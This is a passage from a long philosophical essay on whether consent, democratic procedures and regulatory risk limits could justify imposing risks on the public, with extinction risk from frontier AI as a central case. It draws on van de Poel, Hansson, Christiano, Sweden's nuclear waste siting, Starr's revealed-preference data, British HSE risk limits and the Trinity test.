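The blog post discusses an idea that van de Poel (2015) sets out in detail in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of using it that they cannot easily judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it that. Early on, people can still change the technology but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it.

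Martin and Schinzinger partly answered the veto problem by proposing that when engineers cannot identify everyone affected, a group with similar interests and exposure could consent on their behalf. Van de Poel objects that they do not say whether this group must be unanimous. If it must, one member still has a veto, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is informed consent. He also thinks the information people need to give informed consent may not exist. That objection is weaker, because volunteers can consent to a drug whose side effects nobody knows.

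His alternative starts from the rules for medical research, which he adapts into 16 conditions. The main changes are these:

| Rule in medical research | Van de Poel's condition for technology |
|---|---|
| Each participant gives informed consent | People are informed, democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and people can influence how it proceeds |
| Participants can withdraw | Kept |
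| Researchers monitor the risks and stop if necessary | Kept, with a gradual increase in scale |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | It is reasonable to expect some social benefit |
| Vulnerable people get extra protection | Kept, though extra benefits for them can also satisfy it |
| Participants receive treatment and compensation for harm | Harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, people receive compensation |

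The plant could meet most of these conditions. Its owner could start at a tenth of full production, publish the death rates and help people who want to leave. Van de Poel adds protections for individuals because he worries that a majority might otherwise sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit.

However, if a danger reaches everyone, a person can exercise the right to withdraw only by stopping the whole experiment, which brings back the veto van de Poel wanted to avoid. He says that his conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them. But an AI developer would have to override several at once, since extinction is irreversible and leaves nobody to compensate.

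Van de Poel also relies heavily on learning from mistakes. He warns that predicting the effects of a technology can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely disasters, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. This advice is reasonable for smartphones but much less helpful when a possible mistake would kill everyone, because people then have to judge the danger before they have any experience of it.

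### Häggström on collective consent

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for imposing a risk on everyone without asking them. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though Häggström says some uncertainty remained, and the test went ahead. Because the project was secret, they could not have told the public about the risk or asked for its consent.

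Häggström contrasts Altman with the taxi driver who wants to jump the opening bridge. The driver at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström accepts that individual informed consent is the wrong standard for AI, because of the veto problem, but he thinks the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". Even if AI kills nobody, he expects it to upset every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust for a few companies to do that without the public's agreement. He says getting that agreement would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

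This seems right as a reply to developers who think they needn't ask anyone because they can't ask everyone. But "collective consent" is a slightly misleading name. If 60% of voters approve of AI development, the other 40% have not waived anything. They may have a duty to accept the result, as people accept taxes they voted against, but that duty would have to come from the fairness of the vote, not from their agreement. A vote in the United States, where the leading companies are based, would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk.

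## Can an equal say in the decision replace individual consent?

Procedural egalitarians about risk hold that an imposed risk is legitimate only if the people exposed to it have an equal say in the decision. They try to explain why people should usually accept the result of a vote they lost. In any large group, every decision, including a decision to do nothing, goes against someone. If everyone's vote counts the same, at least nobody has ranked the losers' judgement below anyone else's.

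This makes a fair procedure necessary. It is much harder to defend the stronger view, held by some people, that a fair procedure is enough to make any risk the majority approves permissible. Something can be required without being enough, just as a driver needs a licence but isn't permitted to run people over because she has one.

### The case for an equal say

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) sets two conditions for exposing someone to a risk: the arrangement under which people take and impose such risks must be fair, and she must gain from it herself. Benefit alone is not enough, because an arrangement can benefit everyone and still be plainly unfair. Hansson's example is an imagined society in which the upper class leads a protected life, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

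A generous upper class could meet both conditions by deciding for itself what a fair share was. In his later book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson pairs justice with equal influence. Roughly, each person should have as much control over a risk as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify it. For example, each pedestrian can have a vote on the speed limit, though not a veto over every car.

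Hansson and Hélène Hermansson also drew up seven questions for assessing a risk. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies them to a new type of reactor. The questions distinguish between the people who bear the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. They include how much say the people who bear the risk have in the decision and whether they have all the relevant information. The three groups mostly overlap in traffic, but at the plant the neighbours bear the risk, the patients benefit and the owner decides, and almost nobody belongs to more than one group.

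The American philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a more basic argument for an equal say in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). It goes roughly like this:

1. A just society advances everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about what that requires, and they all make mistakes, often in favour of people like themselves.
3. It is not enough for a society to treat people as equals. They must also be able to see that it does, which Christiano calls public equality.
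4. If one person's judgement settles a matter that affects everybody, the others can see that his judgement counts for more than theirs.
5. So each person should have an equal say in such matters.

The plant's owner may sincerely think that saving fifty people justifies killing ten, and he may be right. But a neighbour can't tell whether the owner would have reached the same conclusion if his own children lived downwind.

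### Risk and domination

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of cars that Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that "they didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think she identified a wrong that other theories of risk miss.

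Their argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. For republicans such as Philip Pettit, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. On this view, someone dominates another person if he can interfere with her choices whenever he likes and without penalty. In Arizona, companies had come from California to escape stricter safety rules, and no law required them to consult residents, so the boy's family depended on the companies' goodwill.

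Republicans hold that a powerful person can dominate others even if the chance that he will use his power is tiny. They do not claim that even a tiny risk dominates whoever bears it. For example, Anthropic's abandoned pledge to halt development may have made people safer while it lasted. But the company could always withdraw it, so on the republican view people were at the company's mercy even before it did.

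An obvious objection is that anyone who throws a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to a risk at will. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that this may involve a little domination, but say that the benefits of letting people play usually outweigh it. They think the benefits to Chandler's residents did not outweigh the domination involved there. Both judgments are plausible, but they offer no way to measure domination against benefits, so their account explains the complaint better than it settles hard cases. It also doesn't naturally cover babies, whom nobody thinks should be independent of other people's decisions. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that endangering a baby is wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care.

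Their argument also supports something slightly different from an equal vote, because republicans mainly want somebody to be able to stop the powerful, while Christiano wants everyone to share the power equally. A court that could close the plant would stop its owner from acting with impunity, even if no neighbour voted on it. Maheshwari and Nyholm recommend involving the people at risk in decisions, but leave open whether that would be enough to end the domination.

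### Outvoted, misinformed or excluded

Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Or he can release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of death:

- send the repairman: 0.9 expected deaths;
- release the gas: 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 expected deaths.

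If the manager held a vote, the repairman might well lose by 10,000 to 1. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. The lives saved are a good reason to send him, but they were already a reason before anyone voted.

The plant's neighbours would also lose a vote, by 50 to 1 if everyone voted for their own survival. But the 50 million could outvote them by the same margin if the plant saved no lives and only made toothpaste cheaper. The philosopher David Estlund has pointed out, about votes in general, that tossing a coin would also give both sides an equal chance, and hardly anyone would let a coin decide whether to kill ten people a year. So a fair procedure can't be enough by itself to justify imposing the risk.

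Voters may also be wrong about the risk. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority's accuracy depends heavily on whether the average voter is more likely to be right or wrong. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, it will be right only about 2% of the time. When a company hides its accident figures, the voters' errors aren't independent, and the company has won their approval by the kind of deceit that would invalidate a patient's consent. An honest mistake does less to undermine the vote's legitimacy, just as a trial can be fair even if it convicts an innocent man, although he still has reason to want an appeal.

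Leaving the decision to experts would not remove the difficulty. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal. Scientists can find out what causes an AI system to discriminate, but their findings don't determine how much discrimination is tolerable. Regulators also have to choose whether to err toward treating safe systems as high-risk or dangerous ones as safe. Hansson adds that experts can be wrong, and that a sensible layperson will count this possibility as part of the risk.

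People outside the electorate have the clearest complaint. Suppose the plant stands just inside a national border, and the wind carries its emissions across. Even a flawless referendum in the plant's country would give people across the border no reason to accept the result, because several million voters would be imposing the risk on them instead of one owner. The natural remedy is to give everyone affected a vote, but the choice of electorate can determine the outcome. The neighbours would probably close the plant if only they voted, but it would probably stay open if the patients voted too. Another vote can't resolve this, because people would first have to decide who could take part in it.

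Even the claim that an equal say is necessary is too strong. A doctor who runs an ambulance service in a dictatorship puts pedestrians at risk without any democratic approval, and she surely does nothing wrong. An equal say seems necessary mainly when a risk is large, people reasonably disagree about it and there is time to ask them.

### Protecting the people who lose

The usual protection for minorities is a set of rights that no majority may override. Christiano himself thinks that a democracy loses its authority when it votes to deny some citizens their equality. A country could, for example, forbid any plant that raised a neighbour's yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000, even if most voters wanted it. This limit would protect the repairman and permit the original plant. But somebody has to choose the limit, and it helps if voters do so before they know who will live beside a plant.

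*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) develops a formal theory of collective consent with protection of this kind. Society only rules out options it considers indefensible, rather than choosing a single winner. An option fails if too few people consent to it or if it places a "disproportionate" burden on some minority. Suppose people can run the plant as it is, fit a filter that saves eight of the ten neighbours, or close the plant. The 50 million might accept all three options, but the protection for minorities could rule out running the plant without a filter. Voters could then choose between the other two.

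Another remedy is to give more votes to people with more at stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010. The plant's neighbours would still lose with ten votes each. They would need more than 50 each to win, which would effectively give them a veto. Extinction is simpler in one respect, because everyone alive would die. But if votes depended on the years people stood to lose, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would get seven or eight times as many as an 80-year-old with eight, and small children would get the most.

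### When people disagree about the moral standard

Whether a cost is disproportionate depends on the moral theory someone applies. An aggregative official would keep the plant open, while an ex ante contractualist would close it. An official who is unsure which theory is right faces moral uncertainty. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) says the literature on acceptable risk has mostly neglected this problem.

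One popular solution is to give each theory a probability, score every option under each theory and choose the option with the highest average. Van de Poel illustrates it with an official who is considering a lockdown during the Covid-19 pandemic. Her social justice theory gives special weight to the most vulnerable:

| Option | Utilitarian score (30% probability) | Social justice score (50%) | Libertarian score (20%) | Average |
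|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The full lockdown wins, but this result depends on all three theories using the same scale, and nobody knows how to compare a libertarian point with a utilitarian one. If the libertarian scores were three times as large, the option of no lockdown would win with 50. The official could avoid the problem by using only each theory's ranking, giving three points to the top option, two to the next and one to the last. The partial lockdown would then win with an average of 2.3, against 2.0 for a full lockdown and 1.7 for none. She would choose a different policy under each of the three calculations, even though her moral beliefs are the same in all of them.

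Van de Poel also objects that the official could not properly justify her decision to the public. People told to stay at home would want a reason, and she could offer only an average over three theories. He prefers deliberation, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. That would at least give those who lose out reasons they could examine. But deliberation often ends in disagreement, and people would still need a vote or some other way to decide.

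### Sweden's municipal veto

A local veto gives a minority more power than its share of the votes would. Under Swedish law, a municipality can refuse certain hazardous installations on its territory, including a repository for spent nuclear fuel. Bråkenhielm (2014) explains in *Transparency, Consent, and Democracy* that the government may sometimes override the refusal in the national interest. But SKB, the company that manages the waste, publicly promised not to build its repository in Östhammar, north of Stockholm, if the municipality refused.

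SKB had begun to look for willing hosts in 1992. Twelve municipalities responded positively, and SKB pursued eight. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected even a preliminary study in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB dropped both. In 2009 it chose Östhammar. The municipal council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020, the government approved it in January 2022, and construction began in 2025.

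The procedure gave local people real influence, since SKB withdrew after two towns said no. But that influence was neither equal nor complete. The council held the veto, so a resident who disagreed with the council had none. SKB's promise was voluntary, and a republican would note that residents were relying on its goodwill. Östhammar could also refuse only the repository, and could not decide whether Sweden should produce nuclear waste. The sociologist Göran Sundqvist described SKB's approach in the 1990s as "technocratic democracy", in which experts define a project and then use democratic procedures to get people to accept it.

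The application ran to about 10,000 pages, which few councillors, let alone residents, could have read and understood. Bråkenhielm also discusses problems considered by an American commission on nuclear waste, which recommended a consent-based process in 2012. Municipal boundaries can leave out people who live just across them, and a poor town may volunteer out of desperation. The most willing town is also unlikely to have the safest rock, so engineers may have to compensate for less safe rock. These problems are serious, but without a veto the same towns might have got the waste with no choice.

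### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a related claim in international law. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), governments must consult a people, through its own representatives, before approving a project that affects its land, "in order to obtain" its free, prior and informed consent. "Free" means without coercion, and "prior" means before the work starts. The people gives or refuses consent as a group, so no individual member has a veto.

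Governments and indigenous organisations dispute whether the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives indigenous peoples a veto. It requires governments to consult them "in order to obtain" their consent, which could mean that a government must get consent or only that it must try in good faith to get it. When the United States endorsed the declaration in 2010, it said it understood the principle to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement. Many indigenous leaders reply that if a government can go ahead after a refusal, it was never really asking for consent. The declaration's wording is stronger in some places, where it forbids governments to relocate indigenous peoples, or to store hazardous materials on their land, without their consent.

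Courts and officials have looked for a middle way between consultation and a veto. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the state needed the Saramaka's consent, not just consultation, for large projects that would have a major impact on their territory. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, argued in 2009 that there was no general veto, but that a serious direct impact created a strong presumption against going ahead without agreement. So the more a project threatens a people, the closer that people's say comes to a veto, much as a doctor needs clearer consent for an operation than for a blood test.

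A similar procedure in India stopped a mine. The company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite in Odisha's Niyamgiri hills, which the Dongria Kondh people regard as sacred. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered the authorities to put the matter to village councils under India's forest law. The state government chose twelve villages, whose councils all rejected the mine, and the national government refused permission in January 2014.

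Östhammar and the Niyamgiri villages could each refuse for themselves because each project would occupy a particular place. Refusal also left SKB free to look elsewhere and Vedanta free to buy bauxite from other mines. No town can refuse the risk of extinction from AI for itself alone, so a municipal veto over superintelligence would let a single council stop it for everyone.

### Who could authorise frontier AI?

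In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

Developers can now continue unless somebody stops them. The statement's second condition would reverse this default by treating public silence as a no. But the signatories did not say whose buy-in they meant or how anyone would measure it. An American election, a worldwide referendum and a favourable opinion poll would satisfy very different ideas of equal influence. Signing the statement gives a person no control over AI development, although enough signatures may persuade politicians to act.

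Surveys reach people who would never sign an open letter. The institute, which was campaigning for a ban, released a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In the survey, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. Random sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the wording matters more. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and the second group might disagree about what would count as proof.

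In August 2024, the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This is good evidence of dissatisfaction, but respondents may have been thinking of job applications rather than extinction. Neither survey was binding, so respondents could influence the risk only as far as politicians and companies chose to let them.

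People care about more than whether they like the outcome. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* describes how they judge whether the authorities have included them, given them reasons and shared the burden proportionately. Surveys that measure only whether people think AI is good or bad miss these judgments, because someone might be enthusiastic about AI and still resent a few executives deciding how much danger she should face.

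*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes people who take a risk from people who are subject to a danger. A sailor who knows about pirates and chooses to sail takes a risk, while a slave on the same ship is only subject to a danger. An American voter is between the two, since she can vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI. A Kenyan farmer is much more like the slave, and even a fair American referendum would not change that, because Kenyans could not vote in it. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

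He has reason to be wary of leaving the matter to the United States or China. In 2025 Pew published surveys of more than 28,000 people in 25 countries. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

Other governments also have some influence. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand safety conditions. The European Union can set rules for any company that wants to sell there. But this gives a Dutch voter far more influence than a Kenyan voter, regardless of how much danger each of them is in.

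A treaty would include more people. If each state had one vote, however, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would have as much influence as India's 1.4 billion, or about 140,000 times as much per person. An assembly chosen by lottery comes closest to equality. In 2021 a group of organisations used a lottery to assemble about 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. If 100 seats were filled by lottery from all 8 billion people, each person would have a 1 in 80 million chance of a seat. That would give people equal influence of a sort only if governments agreed in advance to act on the assembly's decision, and none has done so for AI.

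### Would voting be too slow?

Developers could object that a vote would take too long. Sweden took thirty years to get from SKB's first invitation to the government's approval, while Hubinger's estimate of the danger covers only the next ten. But people do not have to vote on each system separately. For new medicines, legislators set a standard and a regulator answerable to them applies it, usually within a year or so. Developers also decide how fast they work, so people could keep using today's chatbots while they debate superintelligence, just as spent fuel could stay in storage while the Swedes debated where to put it.

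The need to act quickly is a better excuse for not consulting the public first in a real emergency. If a hostile government were weeks away from launching a dangerous system, officials might have to respond first and answer to the public afterwards. That would justify a single decision, but not making decisions this way for a decade.

The more serious worry is that a country that stops to ask its citizens will fall behind countries that don't. If a careful company lowers the risk of extinction by a percentage point, voters who stopped it would add 80 million expected deaths, many of them in countries that had no vote. This is a good reason for voters to let the company continue, and the company is free to tell them so. Voters could also let the company continue only as long as its rivals do, and require it to stop once those rivals agree to stop. That condition would fit the company's own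 argument better than unlimited permission.

Voters might hear all this and still refuse. A company that carried on would be claiming that its judgement about the race should count for more than everyone else's. It might be right about the race, but a surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent.

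## Does consent raise the level of risk that is acceptable?

Most people would let a mountaineer run risks that nobody may impose on a passer-by. Consent could therefore matter even where it isn't required, by raising the limit on how dangerous an activity may be. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, a figure that is still famous although the evidence for it is thin.

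### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr assumed that society had already found a rough balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies, so he could use accident records to infer what risks people were willing to accept, a method called revealed preference. He estimated each activity's risk of death and its benefit in dollars per person, then plotted voluntary activities separately from involuntary ones. At similar levels of benefit, the voluntary activities were about 1,000 times as dangerous as the involuntary ones.

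He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, and that people judge other risks against the chance of dying from disease. That chance averages very roughly 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. If people accept voluntary risks of that size, dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for imposed risks, which is the risk each of the plant's neighbours bears.

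Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and found that his result depended heavily on his assumptions. His involuntary curve rested on four points: cars, airlines, electricity and natural hazards. It is odd to call flying involuntary. Starr had not estimated a benefit for natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but another reasonable method gave at most $100.

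Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to the same data, excluding natural hazards, and found that risk rose with roughly the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities and the 1.8th power for voluntary ones. Each doubling of benefit therefore shrinks the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk by a factor of about 18, and at some point the curves cross. So the data do not support a fixed ratio of 1,000 or any other value. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it, and they noted that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results.

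A more basic problem with the method is that accident records show what people put up with, which may not be what they would accept if they knew the risk and had a choice. A woman who has never heard of the danger from the plant next door, or who can't afford to move, appears in the data as someone who accepts the risk.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits and others the risk of death. All then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including how voluntary it was, how much control people had over it and how much they dreaded it.

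The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They did tolerate more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. Voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that seemed to matter. Slovic argued in 1987 that familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also affected how much risk people would accept.

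These characteristics are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Skiing is voluntary, but it is also familiar, partly under the skier's control, enjoyable for the person at risk and unlikely to kill a hundred people at once. Nuclear power differs in all these respects. A survey that finds people more tolerant of skiing than of nuclear power therefore cannot easily show that consent is the reason.

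Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of risks had barely changed in 35 years. Participants still rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles (64 against 50, on a scale where each person gave the least risky item 10), although cars kill far more people. In 1978, risks rated as involuntary tended to be those rated as new, delayed and poorly understood, but by 2013 involuntariness and lack of control contributed more strongly to dread. This is some evidence that people who call a risk "involuntary" are often reporting another feature of it that they dislike.

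Air passengers consent to fly but have no control over a failing engine. American regulators say the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Regulators evidently don't tolerate much danger just because passengers have consented, though the number of people on each plane presumably matters too.

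### Limits for workers and the public

Regulators do set different limits for people who are usually assumed to have chosen a risk and for people who have not. The best-known British figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these yearly chances of death for one individual:

- above 1 in 1,000, a risk to workers is normally unacceptable;
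- above 1 in 10,000, so is a risk imposed on the public "in the wider interest of society";
- below 1 in 1,000,000, a risk to either group is "broadly acceptable".

Between the upper and lower figures, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE describes the upper limits as equity-based, because they protect each person whatever the benefits to others. Below those limits, it mostly compares costs with benefits. HSE therefore gives individuals the kind of protection contractualists want, but it also adds up costs and benefits across people, which contractualists object to.

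The plant's risk of 1 in 100,000 falls in the middle band. Its owner may operate it, but he has to take every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The second filter, which he could omit under the Hand formula, costs $5 million a year and prevents $1 million worth of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. At that ratio he would have to buy the filter, though the owner of a plant further from the limit might not have to spend as much.

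The limits for radiation differ by more. Under regulations from 1999, an adult worker in Britain could receive 20 millisieverts a year and a member of the public 1, according to Hansard (2002). The limits before that were 50 and 5. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, which replaced the 1999 rules, kept the limits of 20 and 1. A common rule of thumb is that 1,000 millisieverts adds about five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. On that basis, a year at the workers' limit adds a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and a year at the public's limit adds about 1 in 20,000.

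All these figures are upper limits, and actual risks are usually much lower. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, and even in mining and quarrying it was about 1 in 15,000. HSE says its limits "rarely bite", partly because anything that dangerous would normally cause a public outcry first.

The British government is now reconsidering how to apply this framework. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) called nuclear regulation too conservative and said that ministers, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026 the government promised an independent expert panel on how regulators interpret the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, risks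 that would stop a licence application today may become acceptable. Ministers answer to voters, but the risk that people living near a reactor are expected to tolerate could still rise without anyone asking them.

### Does the gap come from consent?

Workers may face ten or twenty times the public's risk, far less than Starr's factor of 1,000. Even this smaller gap might have little to do with consent, because workers differ from the public in several other ways.

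Workers are paid, though probably not much for the danger itself. Otway and Cohen cite wage-setting guides in which job hazards account for at most 10% of pay, and note that larger coal mines generally paid better than smaller ones despite having fewer accidents. Employers can also monitor workers' exposure, whereas nobody measures the dose of every child who lives near a reactor. A radiation worker may wear a badge that records her dose, and her employer can move her to other duties before she reaches the limit.

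The number of people exposed also matters. If 1,000 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, about one will die annually. The same risk would kill about 1,000 of the plant's million neighbours. A regulator who cared only about the death toll would therefore have reason to set a lower limit for the public, even if every neighbour had consented.

These explanations fit HSE's advice on new housing better than consent does. HSE advises against most significant housing developments near a hazardous site if a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Yet someone who buys a new house beside an existing chemical works has chosen the risk more freely than someone who lived there before the works arrived. HSE is stricter about the new houses because refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

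Even so, consent clearly does raise the limit in some cases. Under British radiation law, the ordinary public limit does not apply to people who knowingly and willingly comfort a patient during treatment. A mother can hold her son's hand during a scan, even if she receives a dose that the hospital could not give a stranger in the corridor. European rules also let emergency workers receive more than 100 millisieverts, up to a planned maximum of 500, to save lives or prevent a catastrophe, but only if they are informed volunteers. Consent is necessary here, but the purpose must also be good enough, and the risk is still limited.

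Consent is much weaker in many ordinary jobs. *The risks of new technology* contrasts workers who know that a chemical is toxic with those who handle it before anyone has discovered this. The harm from some pesticides can take decades to appear, so a farm worker who sprays crops before then has agreed to the work but not to the risk of cancer. A miner in a town with one employer may know the dangers and still have no realistic way to avoid them.

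That is a reason not to treat his signature as permission for any risk that suits the mine's operator. A fixed upper limit on risk protects him when he has too little bargaining power to protect himself. The limit also applies to people who choose freely, some of whom might prefer to take the extra risk for the extra pay.

Voluntary activities are not always regulated more loosely. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young. HSE notes that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing is normally for high-risk activities such as storing explosives. But the public expected a very high standard of care from companies that take children canoeing.

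### When everyone dies together

Developers would be making a serious mistake if they argued from HSE's public limit that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction was barely tolerable because it would be each person's chance of dying. If all 8 billion people bore that risk separately, about 800,000 more would die each year, raising the number of deaths worldwide by a little over 1%. That would be terrible, but the survivors could find the cause and stop it. If the deaths all came together, there would most likely be none in a given year, but over a thousand years there would be nearly a 10% chance that humanity had ended.

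HSE does not rely on individual risk alone either. It proposes that an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The withdrawn guidance extends this to other accidents by reducing the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths:

50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so the limit for an accident that kills N people is 0.01/N a year.

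The plant that might explode and kill all million neighbours has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year, which is well within the individual limit. But the limit for an accident that kills a million people is 0.01/1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million a year, and the plant's risk is 1,000 times that.

For 8 billion deaths, the same formula gives 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody should take that number literally, because HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and no one could verify such a tiny probability. But it does show that a limit on individual risk does little to determine whether a risk to everyone is acceptable. HSE also recognises that people may reject a risk because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". If that applies to extinction, no probability of it is acceptable, although applying this strictly would rule out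 almost anything with a remote chance of ending the world.

### Three in a million at Trinity

Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the Manhattan Project, is one of the few people said to have set a numerical limit for a risk to everyone. His colleague Edward Teller first raised the fear in 1942 that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

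The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. In her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. On this version, the figure was the highest risk he would accept, though people often repeat it as the physicists' estimate of the danger.

Hans Bethe, who did much of the early checking, rejected the story. He said the physicists had shown that ignition was impossible, because the fireball would lose energy faster than any reaction in the air could supply it. No known surviving calculation gives a probability of three in a million. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues also concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

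Bethe was right about the physics, but a calculation can contain a mistake, and the chance of one is usually much higher than three in a million. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. A very small probability calculated from a model is therefore only as reliable as the model, and AI researchers have no model as well tested as those of nuclear physics.

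If Buck's figure is accurate, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, during a war that had already killed tens of millions. That might well be acceptable under an equal-weight calculation.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

The obvious counterpart for AI would be a rule that developers may not build a system if the chance of a given harm exceeds some number. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold and contrast it with a capability threshold, which is a limit on what a system can do. For example, a company might require stronger security once its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing for that capability is easier than estimating the probability that someone will use the model to make such a weapon, but it does not show whether the remaining risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

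In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies had begun to define capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They recommended choosing a risk threshold first, working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then basing most practical decisions on those capabilities, because they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide matters directly. A strict numerical limit would also tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. But a company that has no number in advance can persuade itself, once a profitable model is ready, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable.

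They mention the consent of those affected as another possible basis for accepting a risk. For frontier AI, they suggest that regulators have the most legitimacy to set thresholds and that public consultation could help.

The problem remains open. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) looked for unresolved problems at each stage of ordinary risk management, including how to set criteria and decide whether a risk is acceptable. They report that scientists have no stable consensus, that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems, and that some of the developers' new safety practices may undermine established methods. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. In established practice, an organisation chooses its criteria before it measures the risk, which is difficult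 if nobody agrees on what to measure.

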